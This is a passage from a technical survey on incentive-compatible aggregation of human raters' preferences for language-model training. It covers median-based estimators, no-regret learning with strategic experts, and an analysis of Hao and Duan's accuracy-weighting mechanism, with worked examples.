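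The method may well do better than its guarantee. For a single feature, the factor k in the second term isn't necessary, because if every estimate is off by at most 0.1, their median is too. The known lower bound on any method's loss in this setting is only of order √(d/n).

The first term has a more serious problem. If the population is lopsided, the median of the raters' parameters doesn't get close to the mean as the number of raters grows. The proof relies on this convergence for any single population without extreme outliers. Suppose 60% of people have a weight of −1 on formality and 40% have a weight of 4. The mean is 1, so a formal policy is best and gives an average welfare of 1. But in a large sample the median is almost always −1, which leads to an informal policy with an average welfare of −1. Adding raters makes this outcome more certain. The welfare guarantee therefore also requires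 the mean and the median to be equal or nearly equal for each feature.

The method can seem to escape the 1/k theorem because the hyperrectangle condition makes the median strategyproof and a balanced population makes it good for welfare. The welfare guarantee fails if a minority has much stronger preferences than the majority.

### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The guarantees assume that each rater's reward is a linear function of known features. A developer could approximate this by freezing a language model's internal representation of responses and fitting only a final linear layer for each rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar assumption and say their results apply exactly in that case, but only approximately if training also changes the representation or the features omit something people care about. If the representation had thousands of features, √(d/n) would also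 be large unless each rater supplied many thousands of comparisons.

The hyperrectangle condition is harder to defend, because a policy can't make responses both very short and very thorough, or maximise both caution and helpfulness on every prompt. When features trade off like this, taking the median of each weight separately can reward raters for lying, even if the developer has perfect data.

To see this, take the two responses from the earlier example with two raters, where a has features (1/2, 1/2) and b has features (3/4, 0). The policy can move between them only by trading one feature for the other. Suppose there are three raters:

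| | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Rater 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Median weights | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

If everyone is honest, the median weights favour response a. If rater 1 pretends not to care about feature 2, the median weight on that feature drops to 0.3. Response a is then worth only 0.5 under the median weights, so the policy gives response b. Rater 1 gains 0.05, and total utility falls from 2 to 1.725. Rater 1 likes feature 2 but would rather have more of feature 1, and the median can't account for that trade-off.

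Raters also probably don't come from one population that represents everyone whose preferences matter. A developer often hires contractors from a few countries and screens them for agreement with its instructions. These contractors may have similar preferences, which would help the median match the mean, but the result would represent them rather than the model's users. A pool that combines contractors, domain experts and ordinary users could easily have a skewed distribution of preferences.

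Even so, a developer can limit how much a rater gains by exaggerating without relying on any of these assumptions. For example, taking the median of the raters' scores for each response would stop a single extreme report from dominating the result. The training method as a whole still wouldn't be strategyproof, because a rater might gain by changing which of several responses came first.

### What repeated rounds change

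All the guarantees for the Pessimistic Median of MLEs assume offline data. They extend to tasks in which a policy takes several actions in a row, but the raters still judge a fixed set of examples. In online preference learning, a rule that is strategyproof in every round can still be open to manipulation over the whole process.

Suppose a developer compares two styles in the first round and keeps the winner, which then competes against a third style in the second round. Both rounds use a majority vote between two options, which is strategyproof by itself. Three raters have the following preferences:

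| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

If everyone is honest, A beats B in the first round and then loses to C, rater 1's last choice. If rater 1 falsely votes for B over A, their favourite, B wins the first round and then beats C, so rater 1 gets their second choice instead.

Repeated rounds also let a rater affect how informative the data are. In the offline setting, a rater can't change κ_i because the pairs are fixed before anyone answers. In online training, a rater can make a certain kind of response rare in later comparisons, which weakens the limit on what they can gain from later lies. An and Du therefore treat choosing which comparisons to collect as part of the design problem, along with the rule for combining them.

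*The Alignment Game* (2025) gives a more encouraging result about repeated training. It studies two parties who repeatedly select which of a model's outputs to use for further training, and proves that neither can improve its long-run outcome by misreporting its reward function, whatever the other reports. But in this theorem each party makes a single report that determines the whole process. Rater 1 in the example gained by lying in one round and telling the truth in the next, which a single report doesn't allow.

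## Learning from experts who want influence

Honesty over many rounds is easier to guarantee if raters want influence rather than a particular policy. The relevant machine-learning theory is prediction with expert advice. In each round, several experts report the probability of some event, and a learning algorithm combines their reports or picks one. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm adjusts each expert's weight according to how accurate they were. The goal is low regret, which means doing almost as well over time as the best single expert. Schemes that reweight raters of language-model outputs from round to round use these updates.

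Classical versions of the problem take the experts' reports as given, but an expert who benefits from a high weight may report something other than their belief. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of such benefits. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting contest, rewarded its top 2% of forecasters with perks such as paid conference travel. FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls into election forecasts, published ratings of the pollsters.

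An algorithm is incentive-compatible if an expert who wants as much influence as possible does best by reporting their true belief. Honesty also matters for regret because the learner sees only reports. If experts misreport, the learner could do as well as the best reports and still do much worse than the best-informed expert's beliefs. These researchers therefore measure regret against the experts' beliefs, which match their reports if everyone is honest.

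### Raw weights

Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that each expert wants the highest possible raw weight after the current round. In the standard multiplicative weights update, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − ηℓ, where ℓ is the expert's loss (between 0 and 1) and η is a small step size.

Suppose the loss is the squared error, and an expert believes the event has probability b but reports p. Their expected loss is

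b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p = b. Lying therefore raises the expert's expected loss by the square of the distance between p and b. A loss is called proper if an honest report minimizes its expected value. With squared loss, the standard update is already incentive-compatible, because a lower expected loss means a higher expected weight.

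With absolute loss, which is the distance between the report and the outcome, the standard update encourages exaggeration. An expert who assigns the event probability b and reports p expects a loss of b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p. This is linear in p, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless b is exactly 0.5. For example, an expert who believes 0.49 expects a loss of 0.4998 from reporting 0.49 and 0.49 from reporting 0. If a second expert is certain the event will happen, the two beliefs average 0.745, but the learner sees one report of 0 and one of 1 and has to break a tie. This matters in practice, since FiveThirtyEight's pollster ratings were based mainly on absolute error when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote their paper.

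The learner can restore honesty by updating the weights with a proper loss, even if its own performance is still measured by absolute loss. How well it can then do depends on whether it has to commit to a prediction of 0 or 1:

| | Honest experts | Strategic experts, standard update | Strategic experts, best honest update found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner must predict 0 or 1 | 2 | At least 4 | 2 + √2, or about 3.41 |
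| Learner may predict a probability | 1 | Above 1 | 2.62 |

The numbers are worst-case ratios of the learner's loss to the best expert's over a long period. A ratio above 1 means that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that with strategic experts and absolute loss, the ratio stays above 1 for any algorithm that multiplies each expert's weight by a number that depends on the expert's report and the outcome, under mild conditions on how experts respond to the rule.

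A proper loss has to penalize uncertain reports less than absolute loss does, since otherwise an unsure expert would have no reason to admit being unsure. Suppose the learner updates weights by squared loss with a step size of 0.1. For 100 rounds, one expert always reports 0.5 and another always reports 0 and is right half the time. Both have a total absolute loss of 50, but the first has a squared loss of 0.25 per round and the second averages 0.5, so the first ends up with about 15 times the weight. If the first expert then starts making confident mistakes while the second is always right, the learner will follow the wrong expert for about 26 rounds. Smaller steps don't solve this, because they shrink the gap in weights but also make it close more slowly.

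Ordinary data may cause much less trouble. Roughgarden and Schrijvers simulated ten experts who alternated between being well informed and badly informed. With honest updates, the learner's loss was about 2% above the best expert's after 10,000 rounds and 0.3% above after 200,000. With the standard update and experts who exaggerated, the learner's loss was still 14% above the best expert's.

### From raw weight to share

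Freeman and colleagues argue that experts care about their share of the total weight, because doubling everyone's raw weight changes nobody's influence. Squared loss is therefore not enough to make experts report honestly, because each expert's share also depends on the other experts' losses.

In their example, every expert starts with a weight of 1. The first expert believes the event has a probability of 0.5, and all the others report 0. With three experts and a step size of 0.3, the first expert's share after the round is:

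| First expert's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.3978 | 0.3162 | 0.35704 |
| 0.523 (best report) | 0.3996 | 0.3146 | 0.35709 |

If the event happens, the other two experts are completely wrong and lose weight, so the total weight is about 2.3. If it doesn't happen, they are exactly right and the total is about 2.9. The same raw weight is therefore a larger share of the total if the event happens, so the first expert should aim to do a little better in that case, even though this slightly lowers their expected raw weight.

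The gain here is only about 0.00004 of the total weight, and few people would bother to work it out, but it means the standard update is not incentive compatible.

### Betting with shares

The solution that Freeman and colleagues found comes from a betting game that Nicolas Lambert and colleagues designed in 2008. Each player reports a probability and stakes some money on it. Suppose the stakes add up to 1. After the outcome, a player with stake w and loss ℓ gets back

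w(1 − ℓ + average loss),

where the average gives players more influence if they staked more. Players who did better than average make a profit, and the others pay for it. The total paid out always equals the total staked, and nobody can lose more than their stake.

Shares of weight also add up to 1, so the learner can treat each expert's current share as a stake and the payout as their next share. However, staking everything in every round would be too harsh. An expert with a share of 1/40 who was completely wrong when everyone else was exactly right would drop to 1/1,600, and might take a long time to recover. The learner therefore stakes only a fraction η of each share. This gives the Weighted-Score Update:

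new share = old share × (1 − η(own loss − average loss)).

The proof that this is honest takes only a few lines. Write s for an expert's current share. Their own loss also counts towards the average, with weight s, so the new share equals

s − ηs(1 − s) × (own loss) + (a term that depends only on the others' losses).

The expert can't affect the last term, and the number multiplying their own loss is fixed before they report. They can therefore raise their expected share only by lowering their own expected loss, and with a proper loss they do that by reporting honestly. The new shares already add up to 1, so the learner doesn't have to divide them by their total afterward. In the three-expert example, an honest report of 0.5 gives an expected share of 0.35, while a report of 0.523 lowers it to 0.34996.

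The regret bound follows from the fact that no share can exceed 1. With K experts, the best one starts with a share of 1/K, and in each round t the learner multiplies it by 1 − ηL_t, where L_t is the best expert's loss minus the average loss. After T rounds,

(1/K) × (1 − ηL_1) × … × (1 − ηL_T) ≤ 1.

Taking logarithms and using the inequality ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x², which holds for x up to 1/2, gives

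regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

The best choice of η is √(ln K / T), which gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln K). With 40 experts, this bound is 0.038 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.0038 per round over a million. The bound holds when the learner picks one expert at random according to the shares. For losses such as squared error, it also holds when the learner uses the weighted average of the reports.

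For general losses, no algorithm can improve on this rate even when the experts are honest. For squared loss with honest experts, Hedge can keep total regret at around ln K however many rounds there are. Hedge is a close relative of multiplicative weights in which the learner multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ). When Freeman and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether an incentive-compatible algorithm could match that regret bound.

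They also tested the algorithms on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. In the 2018–2019 season, 15,702 people took part, but only 302 made a prediction for all 267 games, so the researchers drew small groups from those 302. The Weighted-Score Update did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, and both did worse than Hedge. The test shows that the honest update loses little accuracy compared with multiplicative weights. It doesn't show whether the update would make people more honest, because all the algorithms received the same forecasts.

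### Experts who plan ahead

Under the Weighted-Score Update, experts who care only about their share after the current round do best by reporting their true beliefs. An expert who looks two rounds ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting. In an example by Freeman and colleagues, two experts start with equal shares. The first expert's true probabilities are 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, and the other expert reports 0.4 and then 0. With a step size of 0.3, the first expert's best report in the first round is about 0.698 rather than 0.7.

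The first expert expects to gain share in the second round, and the update makes the gain proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest when the two shares are equal. Reporting something slightly closer to the other expert's forecast makes a big change in the shares less likely in the first round. The lie raises the final expected share by less than a millionth, although Freeman and colleagues left open whether there are cases with larger gains. (An expert who wanted raw weight under squared loss would have no reason to do this if they thought the rounds were independent. Their final weight is a product of separate factors, and honesty maximises the expected value of each one.)

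Frongillo and colleagues instead accept small lies. They study regularised learning methods, such as Hedge, in which the learner picks the shares that maximise the experts' weighted total score minus a penalty for relying too heavily on a few experts. The experts may care about any combination of their future shares, including only the very last one. They prove that when the step size η is below 1/4, any report more than 4η away from an expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report would give the expert a higher expected payoff whatever the other experts report.

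Roughly, this is because when η is small and everything except one report is held fixed, a change in the expert's score for that round has an almost linear effect on any of their later shares. If the effect were exactly linear, honesty would be optimal, as in the Weighted-Score Update. The slight curvature moves the best report away from the expert's belief by an amount of order η. A larger lie loses more than it gains because the expected squared loss rises with the square of the distance between the report and the belief.

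This also limits the learner's regret. Changing a report by 4η changes its squared loss by at most 8η, so lies add at most 8ηT to the regret. With the right step size, total regret is at most 2√(10T ln K), about three times the bound for the Weighted-Score Update. For 40 experts and 10,000 rounds, that step size is about 0.006, so any sensible report is within about 0.024 of the expert's belief.

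A more common definition of approximate honesty requires only that nobody can gain much by lying. This is weaker because a person may still tell a big lie for a small gain. The forecaster in the earlier contest could raise her chance of winning from 20% to 80% by reporting 0.95 instead of 0.8. If the organiser picked the winner at random 99% of the time and used the old rule otherwise, her lie would gain her just 0.6 percentage points, so the contest would be approximately honest in the weaker sense. But she would still do best by reporting 0.95, and her forecast would be no more useful than before. Frongillo and colleagues instead limit how far a sensible report can be from the truth, which is what the learner needs to make good predictions.

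Their result assumes that experts treat events as independent and wouldn't change their beliefs after seeing the others' reports. It also assumes that each expert responds to a fixed plan of what the others will report, so the proof doesn't cover an expert who adjusts to what a rival did last week. The researchers expect the result to extend to this case.

If players in the betting game choose their own stakes, its honesty guarantee also depends on the assumption of fixed beliefs, as Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) point out in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*. They also note that a player's best stake is all or nothing, so the organiser learns little from it about how much better than the others that player expects to be. They instead compare each player's score with a baseline calculated only from the other players, and charge a fee that grows with the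 square of the stake. Honesty is then optimal however players form their beliefs, and the best stake is proportional to a player's expected advantage. However, the organiser may have to cover a limited loss. A learner that needs shares to add up to 1 also couldn't simply substitute these payouts for the ones in the Weighted-Score Update.

### Exact honesty through lotteries

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first algorithm that is exactly honest for experts who plan ahead and also has vanishing average regret. It builds on a lottery that Witkowski and colleagues designed for forecasting contests. Before each choice, the algorithm goes through every past round and does the following:

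1. It picks one expert at random, with equal probabilities.
2. It gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round.

It then follows the expert with the fewest penalty points and breaks ties at random. Before the next choice, it discards all the points and runs the lotteries again.

An honest report minimises the expert's chance of getting a penalty point in that round's lottery and has no effect on anyone else's points. A penalty point can only reduce the chance that the algorithm follows the expert. Honesty is therefore the best strategy for every future round, provided the expert treats the rounds as independent.

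But lotteries waste information, because each uses only one expert's loss. Frongillo and colleagues show that the original contest, which awards points by lottery for good forecasts, can be slow to pick out the best forecaster. If one of 100 forecasters is perfect and the other 99 are always wrong, the perfect one still wins each point only 2% of the time. The new algorithm's regret is of order √(TK) log T, so it grows with the square root of the number of experts instead of the square root of its logarithm. With 40 experts, those factors are 6.3 and 1.9, before counting the extra log T. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that exact honesty makes regret of about √(TK) unavoidable, but they haven't proved it.

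In practice, a developer would probably lose little by using a simpler update that leaves experts a small incentive to lie. After testing an earlier lottery algorithm on the football data, Freeman and colleagues similarly expected the Weighted-Score Update to be the better choice even with experts who plan ahead, because the known gains from lying were small.

Randomness doesn't always protect against lying, though. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) considers a learner that picks several experts in each round. The learner could treat every possible group as a single expert and apply the Weighted-Score Update, but this is slow because there are 658,008 ways to choose five experts out of 40. It is much faster to add random noise to each expert's total loss and pick the experts with the lowest results. Experts who look one round ahead are then approximately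 honest if the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, but not if it comes from a normal distribution. The tails of a normal distribution thin out ever faster, so a small change in loss can multiply the chance of selection many times for an expert who is far behind.

### Hearing from one expert at a time

So far the learner has heard from every expert in every round. A developer who pays only one rater to judge each comparison sees only that rater's judgment. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, give the example of an agency that can pay only one forecaster $1,000 to research each event. The others have no forecast to report because they don't do the research.

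Learners usually handle this kind of partial feedback by dividing the chosen expert's loss by their probability of selection and recording a loss of zero for everyone else. For example, if the learner picks an expert 10% of the time and they have a loss of 0.2, it records a loss of 2. The recorded losses are right on average, but a very large one could push a share below zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore make the learner pick an expert completely at random in a small fraction of rounds, which keeps every expert's probability of selection from getting too close to zero. Experts can't influence this random choice, so honesty is still optimal for those who look one round ahead.

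The regret of this algorithm is at most 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). With ten experts and a million rounds, that bound is 0.14 per round, compared with 0.003 when the learner hears from every expert. Partial feedback makes learning harder even when experts are honest, but ordinary algorithms then achieve regret of order √T instead of T^(2/3). It was unclear whether the difference was unavoidable when experts must be given a reason to be honest, or whether it came from a weakness in this algorithm or a loose proof. On the football data, the algorithm did only slightly worse than a standard one, which suggested that the bound might be loose.

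Mortazavi and colleagues showed that for every choice of the algorithm's settings, there is a sequence of losses on which its regret is of order T^(2/3). But soon afterwards, *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) showed that a small change to the algorithm reduces its regret to order √(KT ln K). The learner multiplies the chosen expert's loss by 1 − η/q before dividing it by q, where η is the step size and q is the probability of choosing that expert. With a step size of 0.01, this reduces the loss by 2% for an expert the learner picks half the time and by 10% for one it picks a tenth of the time.

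The change works because the Weighted-Score Update is only a first approximation to Hedge. The approximation is accurate when losses are small but poor when the learner divides by a small probability. The change removes most of the resulting error. It doesn't affect an expert's incentive to be honest, because the learner fixes the multiplier before the expert reports, so the expert's next share is still a linear function of their own loss. Zimmert and Marinov also designed an algorithm that never divides by the probability, and another whose regret grows only with log T if one expert is consistently better than the rest.

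For experts who look one round ahead, requiring exact honesty therefore adds almost nothing to worst-case regret, even with partial feedback. The guarantee is weaker for experts who plan further ahead. Komiyama and colleagues extend their lottery to these experts by setting aside random rounds for exploration and running lotteries only on those rounds. This gives regret of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T, the first such guarantee for these experts. Komiyama and colleagues believe that no exactly honest algorithm can improve on T^(2/3), but this is also unproved.

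### What the guarantees need

The main results are as follows, for K experts and T rounds:

| Source and method | What experts want | Reports the learner hears | Honesty | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers, squared loss | Raw weight after this round | All | Exact | Order √(T ln K) |
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers, absolute loss | Raw weight after this round | All | Exact, with a proper update | Grows in proportion to T |
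| Freeman and colleagues, Weighted-Score Update | Share after this round | All | Exact | At most 2√(T ln K) |
| Frongillo and colleagues, Hedge | Any mix of future shares | All | Within 4η of the belief | At most 2√(10T ln K) |
| Komiyama and colleagues, lotteries | Any mix of future selections | All | Exact, if rounds seem independent | Order √(TK) log T |
| Zimmert and Marinov, corrected update | Share after this round | One | Exact | Order √(KT ln K) |
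| Komiyama and colleagues, lotteries with exploration | Any mix of future selections | One | Exact, if rounds seem independent | Order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T |

All of these methods require an outcome that the learner can observe after each round, and questions of taste or tact may not have one. A developer could score raters against a colleague's judgement instead, but that changes which report is best for the rater. Suppose a rater is sure that the first of two responses is better but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the colleague will agree. Their best report under squared loss is then 0.2.

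The methods also require experts who care about their weight and not about the prediction itself. A rater who wants to change the prediction may accept a loss of weight, and the loss from a lie can be very small. Under the Weighted-Score Update with squared loss, a lie reduces an expert's expected next share by a fraction η(1 − s)(p − b)², where η is the step size, s is the expert's current share, p is the report and b is the belief. Keeping regret low over many rounds requires a small η, which also reduces the penalty for each lie. Suppose one of 40 equally weighted raters believes 0.6 but reports 1, and the step size is 0.02, about the best value for 10,000 rounds. The lie raises the average prediction by 0.01 and reduces the rater's expected share by about 0.3%. After 100 such lies, the rater would still have roughly three-quarters of the share that honest reports would have earned.

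## Weighting raters by their past accuracy

Hao and Duan apply this kind of reweighting to language model training, using raw weights and squared error. Their mechanism makes honesty the best choice for raters who want more weight, but only on questions whose answers the developer can eventually check.

### One round of the mechanism

Every rater starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the developer takes the weighted average of the raters' reported probabilities and trains the policy by DPO with these averages as labels. Once the developer learns which response in each pair was actually better, it multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α × (the rater's mean squared error over the round's pairs), where α is a small step size.

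DPO normally needs a winner and a loser, and the formula in the papers doesn't take a probability as input. One natural solution is to count an average of 0.8 as 0.8 of a win for the first response and 0.2 of a win for the second.

Suppose three raters judge one pair, α is 0.1, and the first response turns out to be better:

| | Report | Squared error | New weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
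| Rater 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 34.2% |
| Rater 2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.984 | 33.7% |
| Rater 3 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.936 | 32.1% |

If the raters gave the same reports about the next pair, the weighted average would be 0.574, compared with 0.567 in the first round. The weights change in small steps so that a good rater doesn't lose most of their weight after one unlucky round.

Reweighting takes very little computation, but labelling is much more expensive because 50 raters who all judge every pair do 50 times the work of one.

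### Why honesty pays

As shown earlier, an honest report minimises a rater's expected squared error, so here it also maximises their expected weight. If a rater's belief is 0.7 and α is 0.1, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21 and an expected multiplier of 0.979, while reporting 1 gives 0.30 and 0.970. Honesty is also best for raters who plan ahead, if they treat the rounds as independent.

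The shape of the penalty affects whether raters can gain by misreporting. Under the threshold rule described at the start, a rater who believed 0.6 could double their expected weight by reporting 0.8. A developer can accidentally recreate this problem by attaching a reward to the weights. Hao and Duan note that honesty remains optimal if a rater's satisfaction is any increasing function of their expected total weight, but they can't extend the proof to rewards that depend on the weights in more complicated ways.

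For example, suppose α is 0.1 and the developer pays a bonus to anyone whose weight is at least 0.99 after the first pair. A rater who believes 0.6 and reports it will have a weight of 0.984 or 0.964, and can't get the bonus. If they report 0.7 instead, they have a 60% chance of getting it.

The proof also assumes that raters care about their raw weight. If they care about their share of the total weight instead, a rater can sometimes gain slightly by lying, as in Freeman and colleagues' example, so the Weighted-Score Update is the safer choice.

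### How long it takes to find the best rater

The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight W of all N raters. L* is the best rater's total loss over T rounds, and L is the total of the weighted average losses.

The final total weight is at least the best rater's own weight. The starting total is N, so the logarithm inequality used for the Weighted-Score Update gives

ln(W_final / W_start) ≥ −αL* − α²T − ln N.

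In each round, the total weight also shrinks according to the weighted average loss. Hao and Duan use a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, to show that

ln(W_final / W_start) ≤ −αL + α²T/8.

Combining the two gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/α + 9αT/8.

The best step size is α = (2/3)√(2 ln N / T), which makes the right-hand side 3√(T ln N / 2). Because squared error is convex, the loss of the averaged report is never more than the average of the raters' losses, so the bound applies to the developer's regret too. (Hoeffding's lemma isn't actually necessary. The total weight shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − α × the weighted average loss, which leads to a slightly better bound of 2√(T ln N), the same as for the Weighted-Score Update.)

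With 50 raters, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.05 per round takes about 7,000 rounds. Hao and Duan suggest weekly updates, so this would take about 135 years, or 19 years with daily updates.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and the simulations converge much sooner. In one simulation with five raters, the best rater's share rose above 0.9 within 500 rounds. I calculate from the stated settings that it should pass 0.9 after about 190 rounds, or less than four years of weekly updates. But these raters were unusually easy to tell apart. The best one's reports were always within 0.1 of the correct answer, the second always reported about 0.5, and the other three leaned towards the wrong answer.

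If two raters had mean squared errors of 0.20 and 0.22 and α were 0.05, the better one would need about 2,200 rounds to reach nine times the other's weight. Telling them apart would also matter less, since relying on the worse one would raise the mean squared error by only 0.02.

Ensuring exact honesty weakens the accuracy guarantee. With honest raters and a step size η of 1/2, Hedge's total regret is at most 2 ln N, which is about 8 for 50 raters. By comparison, Hao and Duan's bound is about 350 after 7,000 rounds.

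Hao and Duan prove that Hedge encourages raters to exaggerate, but only slightly. With η = 1/2, a rater who believes 0.7 and wants to maximize their raw weight should report about 0.75, and the best report is never much more than 0.05 away from the rater's belief. If the best rater's beliefs are well calibrated, a lie of that size adds at most about 0.003 to their expected loss per round, or roughly 20 over 7,000 rounds. Hedge with slightly dishonest raters would therefore still have a far better guarantee than the exactly honest mechanism.

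### Equal weights and the median

Neither an equal-weight average nor a median uses the raters' track records, so neither becomes more accurate over time. In the five-rater simulation, when the correct answer is 1, typical reports are 0.95, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.47, with a squared error of 0.28, and their median is 0.4, with a squared error of 0.36. The best rater's squared error is close to zero, so the developer loses about the same amount in every round, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Hao and Duan use a similar case in their proofs, in which one rater is always right and the others keep the combined report far from the truth.

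These proofs show only that the two rules can do badly. An equal-weight average can also beat the best rater indefinitely. Suppose each outcome is a coin toss, one rater always reports 0.7 and another always reports 0.2. Their expected squared errors are 0.29 and 0.34, but the average of their reports, 0.45, has an expected squared error of 0.2525. Hao and Duan's mechanism would eventually give nearly all the weight to the first rater, which would satisfy the regret guarantee but make the combined report less accurate than the equal-weight average.

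The two versions of the work differ on whether the median is truthful. The 2024 paper proves that it isn't, assuming that a rater gets weight only if their report is the median. If everyone else reports 0.4, a rater who believes 0.8 should also report 0.4, since any other report would get no weight. Everyone reporting the same arbitrary number is therefore an equilibrium. The 2026 paper introduces the median as a way to get truthful reports and analyses its regret on that basis, but the paper's conclusion lists the median among the untruthful methods.

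Both views can be correct, because they involve different goals. A rater who wants the combined report to be close to their own belief can't gain by lying when the developer uses a median, but a rater who wants to be the one whose report the developer uses can gain by guessing what the others will say. The median has linear regret even when raters are honest, so that result doesn't depend on which goal they have.

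### New raters, faulty checks and single reports

The 2026 paper also considers raters who join late. Suppose an established rater has weight w_old, a newcomer has a smaller weight w_new, and the newcomer's expected squared error is lower by at least Δ in every round. The newcomer's expected weight overtakes the established rater's within about

ln(w_old / w_new) / (αΔ)

rounds. Hao and Duan describe this as quick, but it depends on the step size. With the recommended α for 50 raters and 7,000 rounds, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight and has an error lower by 0.1 needs about 1,030 rounds, or 20 years of weekly updates. Starting newcomers at 1 would avoid the delay, but weights only ever fall, so anyone could then restore theirs by opening a new account.

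Another extension covers the case where the developer records the wrong outcome with probability ε. A rater's best report then moves towards 0.5, from b to (1 − 2ε)b + ε. With a 10% error rate, someone who believes 0.9 should report 0.82. The bound on average regret rises by 2ε, which is 0.2 here and could easily exceed the rest of the bound.

This result assumes that errors are independent of everything else and equally likely in both directions. If the developer used customers' approval as the outcome and customers favoured flattery, the errors would all favour the more flattering response. A rater who thought that response was worse but expected 70% of customers to prefer it should then report 0.7 in its favour.

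The last extension reduces the cost of labelling by using only one rater's report per round. The developer picks each rater with probability equal to their share, then divides the chosen rater's loss by that probability, with a small correction like the one in Zimmert and Marinov's algorithm. It adds a constant β when calculating the rater's new weight so that nobody's weight reaches zero. Hao and Duan state a regret bound of 2√(7NT ln N).

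However, this bound fails for the mechanism as written. The part of each weight that depends on accuracy keeps shrinking towards zero, even for the best rater, unless that rater is almost perfect. The constant β then dominates everyone's weight, and the developer ends up picking raters almost uniformly at random. Suppose there are two raters, with losses of 0.2 and 0.3 in every round, and a million rounds. After 300,000 rounds, the choice between them is practically a coin toss. Average regret over the whole period is at least 0.035, but the stated bound is about 0.006. (One step of the proof holds only if β is at least 1/2, whereas the recommended β approaches zero as T grows.)

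This problem didn't appear in the paper's simulation because the best rater was almost always right and so lost very little weight. The probability of selecting that rater rose to nearly 0.8 over 2,500 rounds. A developer who can collect only one report per round can instead use Zimmert and Marinov's algorithm, which has a regret bound of the same order.

### What the experiments tested

The 2024 experiment used Reddit posts and a model that summarised them, but Hao and Duan randomly generated both the raters' beliefs and the "correct" preference for each pair of summaries. In the simulation, which had up to 100 raters, the weights of more accurate raters fell more slowly and average regret declined. These results give no evidence about whether the summaries improved or whether people would be honest.

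For the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan used real radio measurements to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify each of four WiFi channels as busy or idle. The data came from five software-controlled radios and covered about 500,000 transmissions. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. The "raters" were sensors with different amounts of noise and bias, and the researchers could check their reports against the recorded channel use.

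The mechanism had a higher win rate than EM, Hedge, the median, a Bayesian method and a recent method for weighting several experts online. Its win rate remained higher for several sizes of GPT-2, and it remained higher than the median's with up to 25 raters. But a sensor has no interest in gaining influence, so the experiment can't show whether the mechanism makes people more honest.

"Win rate" also has an unusual definition here: the share of test questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly and the original model gets wrong. It does not subtract the questions that only the original model gets right. If the original model was right on 60% of questions, and fine-tuning corrected its answers on 20% of all questions but made them wrong on another 30%, the win rate would be 20% even though accuracy had fallen to 50%.

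In a separate simulation with 50 raters, Hedge's average regret didn't fall as the number of rounds grew. Hao and Duan attribute this to the raters' dishonesty, but that is hard to reconcile with the theory. At the step size they recommend for 500 rounds, the lie that most benefits a rater under Hedge is smaller than 0.01, and Frongillo and colleagues prove that Hedge's average regret goes to zero even with strategic experts. The simulated raters may have told bigger lies than were in their interest.

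### When nobody can check the answer

In the 2024 version, the developer learns which response was better from customers' experience with the updated policy. This isn't straightforward for a question of taste, because customers disagree, and a policy that rarely gives one of the two responses provides little evidence about that response.

The traffic questions in the 2026 version avoid this difficulty. California has nearly 40,000 detectors in its road surfaces, and outside companies receive the data after a delay. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such independent check.

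*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* helps explain when it makes sense to score raters at all. It distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** Raters apply the developer's own standards to new cases. The developer can score them against its own answers.
- **Evidence:** Raters provide information about some fact. If the fact is whether a road is congested, a measurement can settle it. If it is what the public thinks, disagreement between raters is part of the answer.
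- **Authority:** Raters help decide how the model should behave, as representatives of the public. There is no correct answer to score them against.

Suppose a developer asks a representative group whether a model should joke about religion, and 30% say no. If the developer treats the majority view as correct, those raters will lose weight in every round. After enough rounds, the weighted group will no longer represent the public, even though everyone answered honestly.

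### Earning weight and spending it later

Most developers would want to ask some questions whose answers they can check and some whose answers they can't. A patient rater can earn weight by being accurate on the first kind, then use that weight on the second.

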